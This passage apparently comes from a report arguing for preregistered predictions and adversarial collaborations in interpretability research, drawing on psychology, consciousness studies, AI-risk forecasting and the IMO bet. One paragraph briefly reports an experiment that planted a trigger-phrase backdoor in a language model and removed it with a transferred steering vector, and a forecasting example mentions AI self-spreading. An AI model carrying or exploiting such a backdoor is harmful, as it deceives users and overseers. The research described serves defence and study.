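- the treatment of refusals and garbled answers, and the version and prompt of any model that grades the answers;
- every variation that the researchers will use to check robustness, all of which they must then report.

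Researchers should disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. They can change the design partway through if they have registered a rule for doing so, such as giving the model more context if its accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%.

Vaccaro answers six objections, two of which apply directly to open-weight models. The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes undisclosed searching easy, and that medical researchers now register reviews of existing studies, which anyone can also reanalyse cheaply. The other objection is that machine-learning researchers already share their code, so others can check the results. Shared code makes it possible to reproduce the reported experiment, but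 it doesn't reveal the versions the researchers tried and abandoned.

Vaccaro's own remedy has a similar weakness, since readers have to trust researchers' accounts of their pilot work. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but expects a dated record to make lying riskier. That may be enough, because most of the problem comes from researchers who would fill in the form honestly but have never had to count how many versions they tried.

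### How often registered predictions succeed

Psychology gives some idea of how success rates change when journals agree to publish failures. Works in Progress' *Doing science backwards* reports a 2021 comparison by the psychologist Anne Scheel, in which positive results appeared in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of registered reports.

Works in Progress gives three likely causes of the higher figure: journals publish few negative results, researchers turn some negative results into positive ones through p-hacking, and psychologists often test hypotheses that are unlikely to fail. Selective publication would have to be extreme to explain the gap alone. If 44 of 100 psychology studies succeeded, journals could publish only about two of the 56 failures even if they published every success, because 44 out of 46 is 96%.

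Scheel's comparison is observational, since psychologists choose which format to use. Someone who doubts a hypothesis, or who wants to repeat a suspicious-looking finding, has a good reason to choose a registered report. This would push the success rate in registered reports below that of psychological hypotheses in general. Reviewers of registered reports can also improve a study's design before it starts, so the format may change the quality of the research as well as which results readers see.

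A large replication project avoids the first of these problems because it tested the same hypotheses twice. As Vaccaro recounts, the Open Science Collaboration repeated published psychology studies and reported the results in 2015. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications, and the replications found effects about half as large. However, some replications may have failed because they differed from the original studies in an important way or were too small to detect a weaker effect.

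Neither figure tells interpretability researchers what success rate to expect, because the rate depends on how risky their predictions are. Their published success rates fall on both sides of 44%, with 13% for Bugaud's hypotheses and 65% for the scored predictions in *Natural Ungrokking*. A research group that registers risky predictions and reports all of them should therefore expect many failures, even if its general theory is sound. If ten independent predictions each had a 44% chance of success, all ten would succeed about once in 3,700 tries. A reader who saw such a run should ask whether the theory was unusually good, the predictions were easy, or some of the failures were missing.

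## Adversarial collaborations and bets between opponents

Researchers who choose their own predictions can choose easy ones, even if they register and report them all, but an opponent would object to easy ones. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. Before anyone collects data, they agree on the test, what each view predicts and who will run the test. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term in the 1980s, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). He came to the method while resolving a feud over theory with Anne Treisman, his colleague and wife.

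When Kahneman advised the organisers of a large study of consciousness, he warned them that participants in adversarial collaborations rarely change their minds after an inconvenient result. Instead, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they invent ways to accommodate it.

A bet requires less cooperation. Two people agree on a future event, each says how likely it is, and they wait.

### Two theories of consciousness

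Neuroscientists take more than 20 theories of consciousness seriously, and decades of experiments have done little to reduce the number. Itay Yaron surveyed over 400 experiments and found that an experiment's design alone largely predicted which theory it would support. Researchers who compare circuits across model sizes are similarly free to choose a method that suits their view.

In March 2018, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the neuroscientist Christof Koch held a workshop for 14 people, including three rival theorists, to plan better tests of theories of consciousness. For one pair of theories, the group never found predictions that differed enough to be worth testing. It had more success with Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). GNWT holds that people become conscious of something when the brain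 broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. IIT identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is probably at the back of the brain.

The organisers formed the Cogitate Consortium, which included both theorists and a larger number of neutral researchers. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reported the results from 256 participants. Of these, 120 were scanned with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields.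 The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their brains.

Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for two target images. Most images required no response, which helped separate the brain activity involved in seeing something from that involved in reporting it. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data. For the fMRI and MEG recordings, they used data from a third of the participants to settle the analysis details, added those details to the registration, and then tested the predictions on the other two thirds.

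| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Mainly at the back; adding data from the front does not help | The prefrontal cortex too | Both regions distinguished faces from objects; only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some sites at the back tracked the duration; the second prefrontal response was missing |
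| Which areas work in synchrony? | Visual areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | The registered measure supported neither; an exploratory measure favoured GNWT |

The missing second response is the clearest failure for GNWT. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pair of responses. The method detected such pairs at ten electrodes in visual areas, and 123 of the prefrontal electrodes responded when an image appeared, so weak signals are an unlikely explanation.

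IIT's main failed prediction was lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. The evidence here is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas the prediction concerned, while the rival prediction was tested with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

IIT passed the test about duration, but the criterion was lenient. Its prediction had to hold for only one aspect of the image (its category, identity or orientation). Activity at 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long the image lasted. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although participants could still see the face.

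The collaborators had agreed which predictions mattered most to each theory, but they had no formula for combining the results. When they announced the findings in New York in June 2023, they showed a chart with successes in green and failures in red. IIT had more green, and the audience reacted as if it had won, while the project's leaders insisted that nobody had. Ferrante and colleagues say the field urgently needs a quantitative way to combine such evidence.

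### How a theory survives a failed prediction

Neither side conceded. Melanie Boly, who supports IIT, suggested that the electrodes had sampled too few places to detect the lasting synchrony. Dehaene suspected that participants' minds had wandered before the image disappeared, so its disappearance did not change what they were conscious of. In a later reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, GNWT's proponents stressed the predictions that had succeeded, such as the brief response after an image appears.

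These explanations may be right. Boly's fits the small number of electrodes in early visual areas, and Dehaene's is plausible given that participants watched hundreds of similar pictures. Both explanations also show that a prediction depends on more than the theory. GNWT predicts a second burst of activity only if one also assumes that the broadcast involves the prefrontal cortex, that participants keep attending until the image disappears, and that the instruments can detect the burst. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which, and theorists usually give up an assumption first.

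The consortium had foreseen this. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core, which is hard to test directly, and a testable proposal about where in the brain that core operates. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could revise the location and keep the core. Dehaene complained that nobody had really tested IIT's mathematics.

Outsiders raised related objections, as Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times*. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a rival theory who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, thought the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. In an open letter, he and 123 others called IIT pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Joel Snyder, another critic, argued that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

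Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) develop that last point in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Some other theories also require the prefrontal cortex to represent what a person sees, so the failure counts against all of them and cannot distinguish between them. A test can distinguish between two theories only where their predictions conflict. If one makes a prediction and the other doesn't, the result can count against only the first.

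The continuity claim also relies on auxiliary assumptions, such as that an attention score will identify an induction head and that the two models' training data are similar enough. A supporter can blame a failed prediction on the data, and the findings of Hernandez and colleagues would lend that explanation some support. If the prediction succeeds, an opponent can say that the model is still too small for the discontinuity to appear.

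Opponents can limit these excuses by listing them beforehand and checking each one separately. For GNWT, the ten electrodes in visual areas ruled out the excuse that the method could not detect the pattern. Sion did not test whether the probe could read simple facts until the prediction had failed.

An adversarial collaboration may be worthwhile even if the adversaries don't change their minds. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who admired the study, told Zimmer that the best one can hope for is "that other people may change their minds".

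### Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

Some disputes concern events too distant for any experiment to settle. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which domain experts and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about threats to humanity, including AI. FRI followed it with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the 22 participants as a mix of forecasters and experts in two camps, one concerned about the danger AI poses over the next century and one sceptical of it.

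The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants about cruxes, questions whose answers would change what someone expects. Its replication package, *adversarial-collab*, contains each participant's conditional forecasts, meaning how likely they would consider a catastrophe if a crux turned out one way or the other. The code uses these to calculate a crux's value of information, roughly how much its answer should be expected to change a forecast.

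A crux can bring two people closer to agreement, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose they disagree about whether, by an agreed date, an AI system will be able to spread between computers on its own.

| Participant | Chance of catastrophe now | Chance that the answer is yes | Chance of catastrophe if yes | Chance of catastrophe if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 30% | 50% | 36% | 24% |
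| Sceptical | 2% | 10% | 11% | 1% |

The two forecasters start 28 percentage points apart. A "yes" would leave them 25 points apart and a "no" 23. The gap narrows either way because they disagree about how likely a "yes" is, and whoever is more surprised by the answer moves further. But most of the gap would remain, even though the question matters to both of them. Some questions would not narrow the gap at all, such as one whose answer taught both people something about AI but added five points to both forecasts.

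The discussions in 2023 did not bring the camps together. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to the other side doesn't explain their disagreement, since getting so much of both would then have changed their views much more. That goes a little too far, because most of what participants heard was argument about existing evidence, and they may still lack the facts that would settle the matter. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), describes the work in its subtitle as an exploration of the method's limits.

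The camps agreed more about longer periods. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), an account of the research, reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, so their disagreement with the other camp is partly about timing. A dispute about mechanisms could also be partly about timing. Someone who expects an abrupt change, but only in models a hundred times larger than any that exist, will make the same predictions about every available model as someone who expects no abrupt change, so no test that researchers can run now would show which of them is right.

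### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Koch conceded a 25-year-old bet to the philosopher David Chalmers on the same evening that Boly and Dehaene explained away their failed predictions. He lost because neuroscientists had not yet identified the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with a conscious experience. A bet with a deadline can make someone admit that an event did or did not happen, which is easier than admitting that a theory is wrong.

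Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to use bets in a dispute about the pace of AI progress. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky thought an abrupt jump much more likely. The smooth view relies partly on the observation that most innovations have little impact. In a transcript of a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger found this puzzling, because an algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning that needs little computing power either exists or doesn't, regardless of the history of innovation.

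Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that he could hardly lose before 2045 unless the world ended, so Yudkowsky would collect only just before the end. Christiano also rejected some of the predictions Yudkowsky attributed to him, and remarked that events seldom refute a worldview and more often weaken it modestly. They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

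The one disagreement that remained between Christiano and Yudkowsky was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for school pupils. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a less than 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

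Christiano defined the "hardest" problem in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 when the topics met certain conditions, so that nobody could choose it afterwards. A commenter objected that this rule might select a problem that is hard for people but trivial for software, and cited a 2005 problem with a one-line machine proof. Christiano agreed that this could happen.

Christiano then wrote down how an AI winning gold would change his forecasts. He might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability. If no AI won gold, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, since both had expected that. The post includes no similar commitment from Yudkowsky.

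Christiano also said the bet was a weak test. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and investment had been low, so a surprise there would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded and lucrative fields. He thought other questions would have been more revealing, but the two of them could not find one they disagreed on.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported results at gold-medal level. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI gave its experimental model two sessions of four and a half hours, the same as human contestants, without tools or internet access. On Manifold, traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano said only the 2025 contest still counted. A commenter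 on Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed it.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the models won by solving the five easier problems and failed the one hard one. All five were significantly easier than the hardest problem that AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved a year earlier. Christiano had partly anticipated this case. He had written that if an AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but "somewhat more" cautiously, though he gave no number. His most precise commitments therefore applied to a clearer win than the one that occurred.

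By then, one commenter had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". Yudkowsky had been closer to right about the medal, but the medal question is a small part of the dispute about whether progress is smooth.

### A collaboration about mechanisms

None of these three cases involved looking inside a neural network, but much of their design would suit a test between the continuity claim and the discontinuity view, beginning with how the two sides choose what to test. Those who hold the discontinuity view would need to name a mechanism they expect to change and the model size or capability at which they expect it to do so. Otherwise, only the continuity claim could be proved wrong. The two sides might disagree more about a mechanism for planning ahead than about induction heads.

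They would then have to agree on when two models have "the same mechanism". They could start with small models and collect pairs of components that both sides consider the same, and pairs that both consider different. They could then register a measure that sorts these pairs correctly and apply it to a larger model. Hard cases are useful, such as the GPT-2 heads that behave like induction heads but seem to work differently. A measure that matches them with ordinary induction heads is detecting shared behaviour rather than a shared mechanism. If the two sides can't agree how to classify such heads, part of their dispute is about the meaning of "mechanism", and testing a larger model will not resolve that part.

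A neutral team with access to the larger model's weights would run the test. Ideally, neither side would have had access to that model before registering its predictions. A developer's own researchers would be a poor choice for the neutral team if they had already argued for one of the views.

An interpretability team running an adversarial collaboration could record more than Cogitate did. Surgeons place electrodes where a patient's treatment requires them, and Cogitate had so few in the early visual areas (12) that Boly could argue the signal was elsewhere. A team with a model's weights can record every activation and repeat the run exactly. It could still fail to recognise a mechanism it had recorded, so it should first check that its methods find a known mechanism in the same model. It could also copy Cogitate's two stages by settling the analysis on one set of models and testing the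 predictions on another.

Finally, each participant would state in advance what they would believe after each possible result. Christiano's experience suggests also giving numbers for partial results, because these are common. For example, the larger model might contain the mechanism but rely on it less, or it might use two mechanisms for a task the small model did with one. The participants should also say what they would conclude if the team's check on its own methods failed.

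Opponents can use FRI's conditional forecasts to identify a bad test before running it. If a sceptic would assign the same probability to the discontinuity view whatever the result, the study cannot persuade that person, and the two sides should look for another mechanism to test.

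## Why advance predictions about large models' internals are rare

Researchers have registered hardly any predictions about the internals of large models, though an adversarial collaboration about mechanisms would need them. Outsiders often lack access to the weights, and a researcher gains little by registering a prediction that might fail. Models and methods also change quickly, and some researchers think it is too early to commit to predictions about mechanisms. Open-weight models help to separate lack of access from the other explanations, because anyone with enough computing power can test a prediction on them.

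### How rare they are

Nobody seems to have counted the preregistered papers in interpretability, or in machine learning generally. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv and two of the wider web found no such count. The nearest equivalent is a 2021 search of the main archive of language research, in which van Miltenburg and colleagues found four papers that mentioned preregistration. The *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* asked authors about baselines, datasets, random seeds and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run), but its summary does not mention preregistration.

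Interpretability preregistrations would be hard to count because they are scattered. According to Vaccaro, ClinicalTrials.gov holds over half a million entries and the Open Science Framework over 100,000 public ones. Anyone can search those registries, but interpretability researchers who register a plan mostly keep it with their own code. The plan for *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how much circuit findings depend on the analysis, is a labelled version in a public repository. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) calls its analyses "prespecified", so a search for "preregistered" could miss it.

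*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025 and suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027. Only a handful of registered studies of language models' internals are known, nearly all of them preprints from 2026. These counts cover different years and kinds of publication, so they don't give a true rate of registration, but registration is clearly the exception.

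Few of these studies test whether a mechanism carries over to a larger model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* registered a comparison of two ways to estimate the effect of ablating a set of SAE features. The method predicted to be more accurate was more accurate in all four models. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) registered a prediction about the geometry of features in Gemma, and the result was the opposite.

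*HiPACE* (2026) comes closer to testing continuity. It examines feature absorption, in which an SAE feature for a general concept stays inactive on some examples because a more specific feature has taken them over. For example, a feature for animals might not respond to "dog". The study used 80 groups of related nouns to test whether a theory of absorption would hold at a larger scale, in Pythia-160M, which still has only 160 million parameters. The theory implied a negative correlation, but the measured correlation was +0.41, so the registered prediction failed. *HiPACE* leaves the question open under a corrected measure.

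### Access to weights

Many companies offer their most capable models only through an API, which lets users send text and receive the model's output. This is enough to test predictions about behaviour, but testing predictions about mechanisms requires more access, as the table shows.

| Access | What researchers can measure | A prediction they could test |
|---|---|---|
| API that returns text | The model's answers | The model will continue a random sequence of words when it repeats |
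| API that also returns probabilities | How strongly the model favours one next word over another | The model will favour "she" over "he" after "Sue cried because" |
| Weights, or remote access to activations | Attention, features and the effects of ablation | Ablating five attention heads will remove half of the model's improvement on repeated text |
| Weights saved throughout training | When a mechanism forms | Those heads will form before the model has read a given amount of text |

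This limit came up in the dispute over Anthropic's 2024 paper on SAE features. Casper had complained that the paper did not show SAEs could compete with other methods. A commenter on his post replied that independent researchers could run some of the experiments he wanted, but only Anthropic could test whether the method worked at that scale. This was a fair point about Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic has not released its weights.

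Outsiders can now study open-weight models that are much more capable than Claude 3 Sonnet. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported Xiaomi's claim that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis gives the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58. Someone who expects mechanisms to change only in the most capable models could still say that the change happens somewhere between those two scores.

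Large open-weight models are expensive to run. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Shared facilities can reduce the cost to individual groups. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project with US government funding, hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely.

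Outside evaluators might be able to test predictions about closed models. In September 2026, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. But embedded evaluators would not necessarily have access to the weights. They could test a registered prediction only if the company let them experiment on the model's activations, and readers would learn of failed predictions only if the evaluators were free to publish them.

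Small inconveniences can also lead researchers to use smaller models. *HiPACE* originally registered Gemma-2-2B but switched to Pythia-160M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters, because users must accept Gemma's licence manually.

Lack of access is a good explanation for why outsiders have not tested predictions about the internals of Claude or GPT models. It does not explain why predictions are also rare for open-weight models, or why the companies' own researchers, who have always had the weights, rarely make them. A researcher who can look for a circuit in a model can first write down what they expect to find, which takes no extra computing power.

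### Small stand-ins for closed models

Upadhyay and colleagues propose one remedy for the access problem, a law that would make companies release small "analogs" of their most advanced models. A company would have one to three months after deploying the full model to release the analog's weights. The analog would have a similar architecture and the same training data, and the company would also train it to imitate the full model's outputs (distillation). Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training an advanced model. Under their size limits, the full model would have between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters.

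Outsiders could then study the analog and register predictions about the full model, but only the company could test them. The law would also have to require the company to run the registered test on the full model and publish the result, whatever it was. The company could do this without releasing the full weights.

The proposal assumes that findings in small models transfer to large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a back door in a model, so that a trigger phrase caused harmful behaviour. A steering vector from a smaller model cut the trigger's success rate from almost 100% to below 5% in two larger models, so an intervention can transfer, at least among models of up to 3 billion parameters. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite a correlation above 0.9 between the geometry of token embeddings in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Embeddings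 are the vectors that represent tokens where text enters or leaves a model, so this finding provides little evidence about the circuits in the layers between.

Other parts of Upadhyay and colleagues' case are weaker. They cite a 2023 Anthropic study as finding matching features in models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, but Anthropic says the study examined a small one-layer transformer. They also say that small networks pack several features into each direction, while larger ones gradually give each feature its own. They take this as support for transfer because the features themselves are supposed to stay the same. But the internal organisation still changes with size, and the toy experiments they cite for this found a phase transition, the sort of change that proponents of the discontinuity view expect. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours unique to the largest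 models might not appear in an analog, and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

The Pythia models roughly illustrate how an analog could mislead. Pythia-70M has 5% as many parameters as Pythia-1.4B, the largest ratio the proposal would allow. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from each model and measured how much of a circuit's accuracy remained when they kept only the connections shared by all the circuits from that model. The figure was 71.4% in the small model and 13.7% in the large one. Someone who had studied the small model and predicted that the shared connections would preserve most of the accuracy in the large one would have been badly wrong.

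The comparison is imperfect because nobody distilled Pythia-70M from the larger model, and a real analog might resemble its full model more closely. The circuits extracted from the largest model also varied more from run to run, which leaves fewer connections common to all of them even if the mechanism is the same. A registered prediction would have to allow for that variation.

Pythia also shows that a lack of small models is not the main reason advance predictions are rare. Researchers can already download every size in the family, along with snapshots from training, but most comparisons across those sizes have no registered prediction.

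### What researchers gain and lose by registering

Suppose a research group has found a circuit in a small model and plans to look for it in a larger one. Without registering a prediction, the group can publish either result, as a paper about a mechanism that persists across scale if the circuit is there or about a new mechanism in large models if it isn't. If the group first registers a prediction that the circuit will be there, not finding it also becomes a public failure. Unless reviewers give credit for registration, the group gains nothing by taking that risk.

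*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes similar pressures on people who check existing work. Researchers are under deadlines to publish as many novel papers as they can, and checking part of someone else's paper does little for a career. Negative results and replications often end up in blog comments, chat servers or private messages. For example, a comment on a blog post reported that a stricter test of the well-known GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects recovered only a fraction of the original effect.

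This is testimony from people in the field rather than survey evidence, but it fits what is known about AI publishing. None of the top twenty AI journals supported registered reports in 2021, and the workshops that tried the format ended after a few years.

Researchers trained in machine learning may also be used to a different safeguard against adjusting an analysis to suit the result. Vaccaro points out that benchmark studies limit such adjustments by using fixed test sets and standard measures. Experiments on the behaviour of AI agents usually have no such test set, and neither do most claims about mechanisms. Interpretability researchers have therefore inherited the fast, informal style of benchmark research without the test set that limits these adjustments.

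Company laboratories decide which internal results to release, and Casper has criticised Anthropic for not submitting its interpretability papers to peer review. A company could make 20 predictions about its next model, see 12 of them fail and publish a paper about one success, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. A company could address this without revealing commercial secrets. Before training ended, it could give a third party the hash of a file containing all its predictions, then publish the whole file on an agreed date. Using a single hash for the complete list would prevent the company from revealing only the successes.

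The paperwork for preregistration is a minor burden, smaller than giving up the freedom to change the question later. *The Case for Preregistration in Cell Biology* reports that biologists in basic research also avoid preregistration, partly because they believe it is burdensome and impractical for exploratory work. Its author replies that most of them already write a basic plan in a lab notebook, so uploading it takes little effort. The same applies to researchers who keep notes in a code repository.

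A failed prediction can still be publishable. The study of feature geometry in Gemma includes the phrase "A Preregistered Reversal" in its subtitle. *HiPACE* reports its failure in an appendix, following a commitment to publish the result of its final test regardless of the outcome. Both are preprints, though, and it is unclear how conference reviewers would treat them.

Incentives explain why predictions about open-weight models are rare better than access does, because the incentives are the same for GPT-2 as for the largest model available. But incentives can change. In *Preregistration Prevalence* (2023), the psychologist Uri Simonsohn recalls that preregistration was almost unheard of in psychology ten years earlier. The word first appeared in its present sense in *Psychological Science*, one of the field's main journals, in January 2014. Psychologists had also been under pressure to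 produce novel, positive results, but failed replications and encouragement from journals changed their habits. Interpretability has had some disappointing replications, but nothing on the scale of psychology's.

### Models and methods that change

The safest time to register a prediction is before a model's release, but the model may have a different design from the one the researchers expected.

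A prediction about an ordinary transformer can become ambiguous when applied to a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary transformer passes every token through the same MLP in each layer, while a mixture-of-experts layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Suppose someone had predicted that ablating the MLP in one of the middle layers would remove a model's ability to recall capital cities. In a mixture-of-experts model, this could mean ablating all the experts in that layer or only those the router chose, and the two tests might give different results.

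Changes in training can cause similar trouble. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A small model might add two numbers in a single pass, using a circuit that researchers understand well. If a larger model writes the sum digit by digit, the old circuit might still be present but no longer compute the answer. The prediction that "the larger model will use this circuit for addition" would be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Architectures could change even more, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists transfer beyond transformers among the open problems.

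Closed models can also disappear or change without notice. Vaccaro notes that a provider may update a model without changing its name, which makes earlier results harder to reproduce. Open-weight models avoid this if researchers record the file's hash. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, slightly changes the activations, so researchers should record that too.

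A prediction may also never be tested if researchers lose interest in the method it depends on. In 2024, SAEs were the most prominent way to find features in large models. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than simpler probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and made SAE research a lower priority. A prediction about which SAE features the next model would contain can be scored only if someone trains an SAE on that model.

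Careful wording can deal with much of this. A researcher can make a prediction conditional on the model's design and void if the condition fails, as people do with bets. The plan can name a second measure in case the first becomes obsolete, as well as a person and a date for scoring the result. Simple measures are likely to last longer. For example, anyone can compute the attention score for induction heads from a transformer's attention patterns, without an SAE.

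Plans can also change after registration. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis which found that only 15 of 92 published studies with preregistrations had followed their plans completely. An amendment does little harm if researchers date it and make it before they see the relevant data. *HiPACE* recorded its change of model this way.

Changes in models and methods mostly explain why researchers make few predictions about future models, but they aren't a good reason to avoid predictions about existing open-weight models. The weights won't change, researchers know the architecture, and they can choose a current method. They do have to show that they haven't already seen the result, which is easier for a new measurement than for one that other groups have published.

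### Whether the field is ready

The most serious objection is that a prediction needs a stable unit, such as a feature or a circuit, and researchers do not yet agree on what these units are or how to find them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could look for them. Barez and colleagues list an "ontology question", about interpretation and truth, among the field's open problems.

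This caution is reasonable because the tools can be unreliable. Lan and colleagues cite one study in which SAEs trained from different random seeds produced different features, and another in which automated labelling found features that seemed interpretable in a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a label can look convincing even when the feature doesn't represent a learned concept. *Explanation Multiplicity* ran a registered sweep of 1,320 combinations and found that circuit evidence often changed between defensible ways of doing the analysis, with a flip rate of 0.73. The choice of measure had the most influence, but agreeing on one would have reduced the rate by only 0.14.

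Experts can disagree even about very small networks to which they have complete access. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), on networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The shuffles of a deck of cards are one such group, in which one shuffle followed by another amounts to a third. The two papers reached contradictory conclusions about how the networks combine the elements. Wu and colleagues (2025) later found that both papers were partly right, but that their experimental methods had made the results impossible to compare.

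On this view, a researcher who registers a prediction today has to choose one measure from many, almost arbitrarily. If the prediction fails, the measure may be at fault, and if it succeeds, registration makes an arbitrary choice look better justified than it is. Suppose researchers had registered predictions ten years ago about what single neurons represent in larger networks. Many would have failed because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Those failures would have shown little about the effects of scale, and the effort might have delayed the move to studying features.

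This is a good argument for exploring first, but it is hard to reconcile with the continuity claim, that findings from small models carry over to larger ones. If the units are too unsettled to support a prediction about a larger model, they are also too unsettled to support that claim. Researchers can reasonably say it is too early to predict whether a mechanism will appear in a larger model, but not if they also claim that it will.

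Researchers can combine exploration with registered tests. They can explore one set of models freely, write down what they expect, test it on models they have set aside, and use any failures to guide the next round of exploration. *Natural Ungrokking* follows this pattern and holds back some trained models for the next round of registered predictions.

Researchers who cannot yet say which component matters can register how they will look for it. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that a plan could specify a selection or tuning procedure instead of its outcome. In interpretability, researchers might specify the search program, the threshold and the prompts, then predict that the heads the program selects will account for at least half of the effect. To avoid relying on one arbitrary analysis, they could list 40 reasonable analyses and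 require the prediction to hold in at least 30.

Researchers can also check their methods on networks whose mechanisms they already know. Lan and colleagues mention InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits. A method that cannot find the circuits in these models should not be used to score a prediction about a larger one. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because networks built to contain a particular circuit may be easier to analyse than ordinary ones.

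Registered tests can help exploration too. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* credits three of its most useful results to numerical pass marks set before the analysis, explaining that they made failures "sharp instead of negotiable". One result was that, near the end of training, a popular shortcut for estimating the effect of changing a component gave estimates that were negatively correlated with the measured effects.

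The scientific objection explains much of why researchers rarely register predictions about open-weight models. It is a good reason not to register a list of the features that a larger model will contain, or a complete circuit for a complicated task. But the objection is weak for induction heads, because researchers have had a usable behavioural definition of them since 2022. When such a definition exists and the weights are public, the lack of incentives is a more likely explanation.

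### Reviewing claims continuously

Lan and colleagues propose a different way to make findings more reliable, an online platform where researchers could review interpretability claims at any time, including long after publication. Users would post replications, failed experiments and partial results that do not amount to a paper, and the platform would record who contributed what. Lan and colleagues hope this record would give researchers a reason to do work that journals ignore, because they could use it much as programmers use a public portfolio of code.

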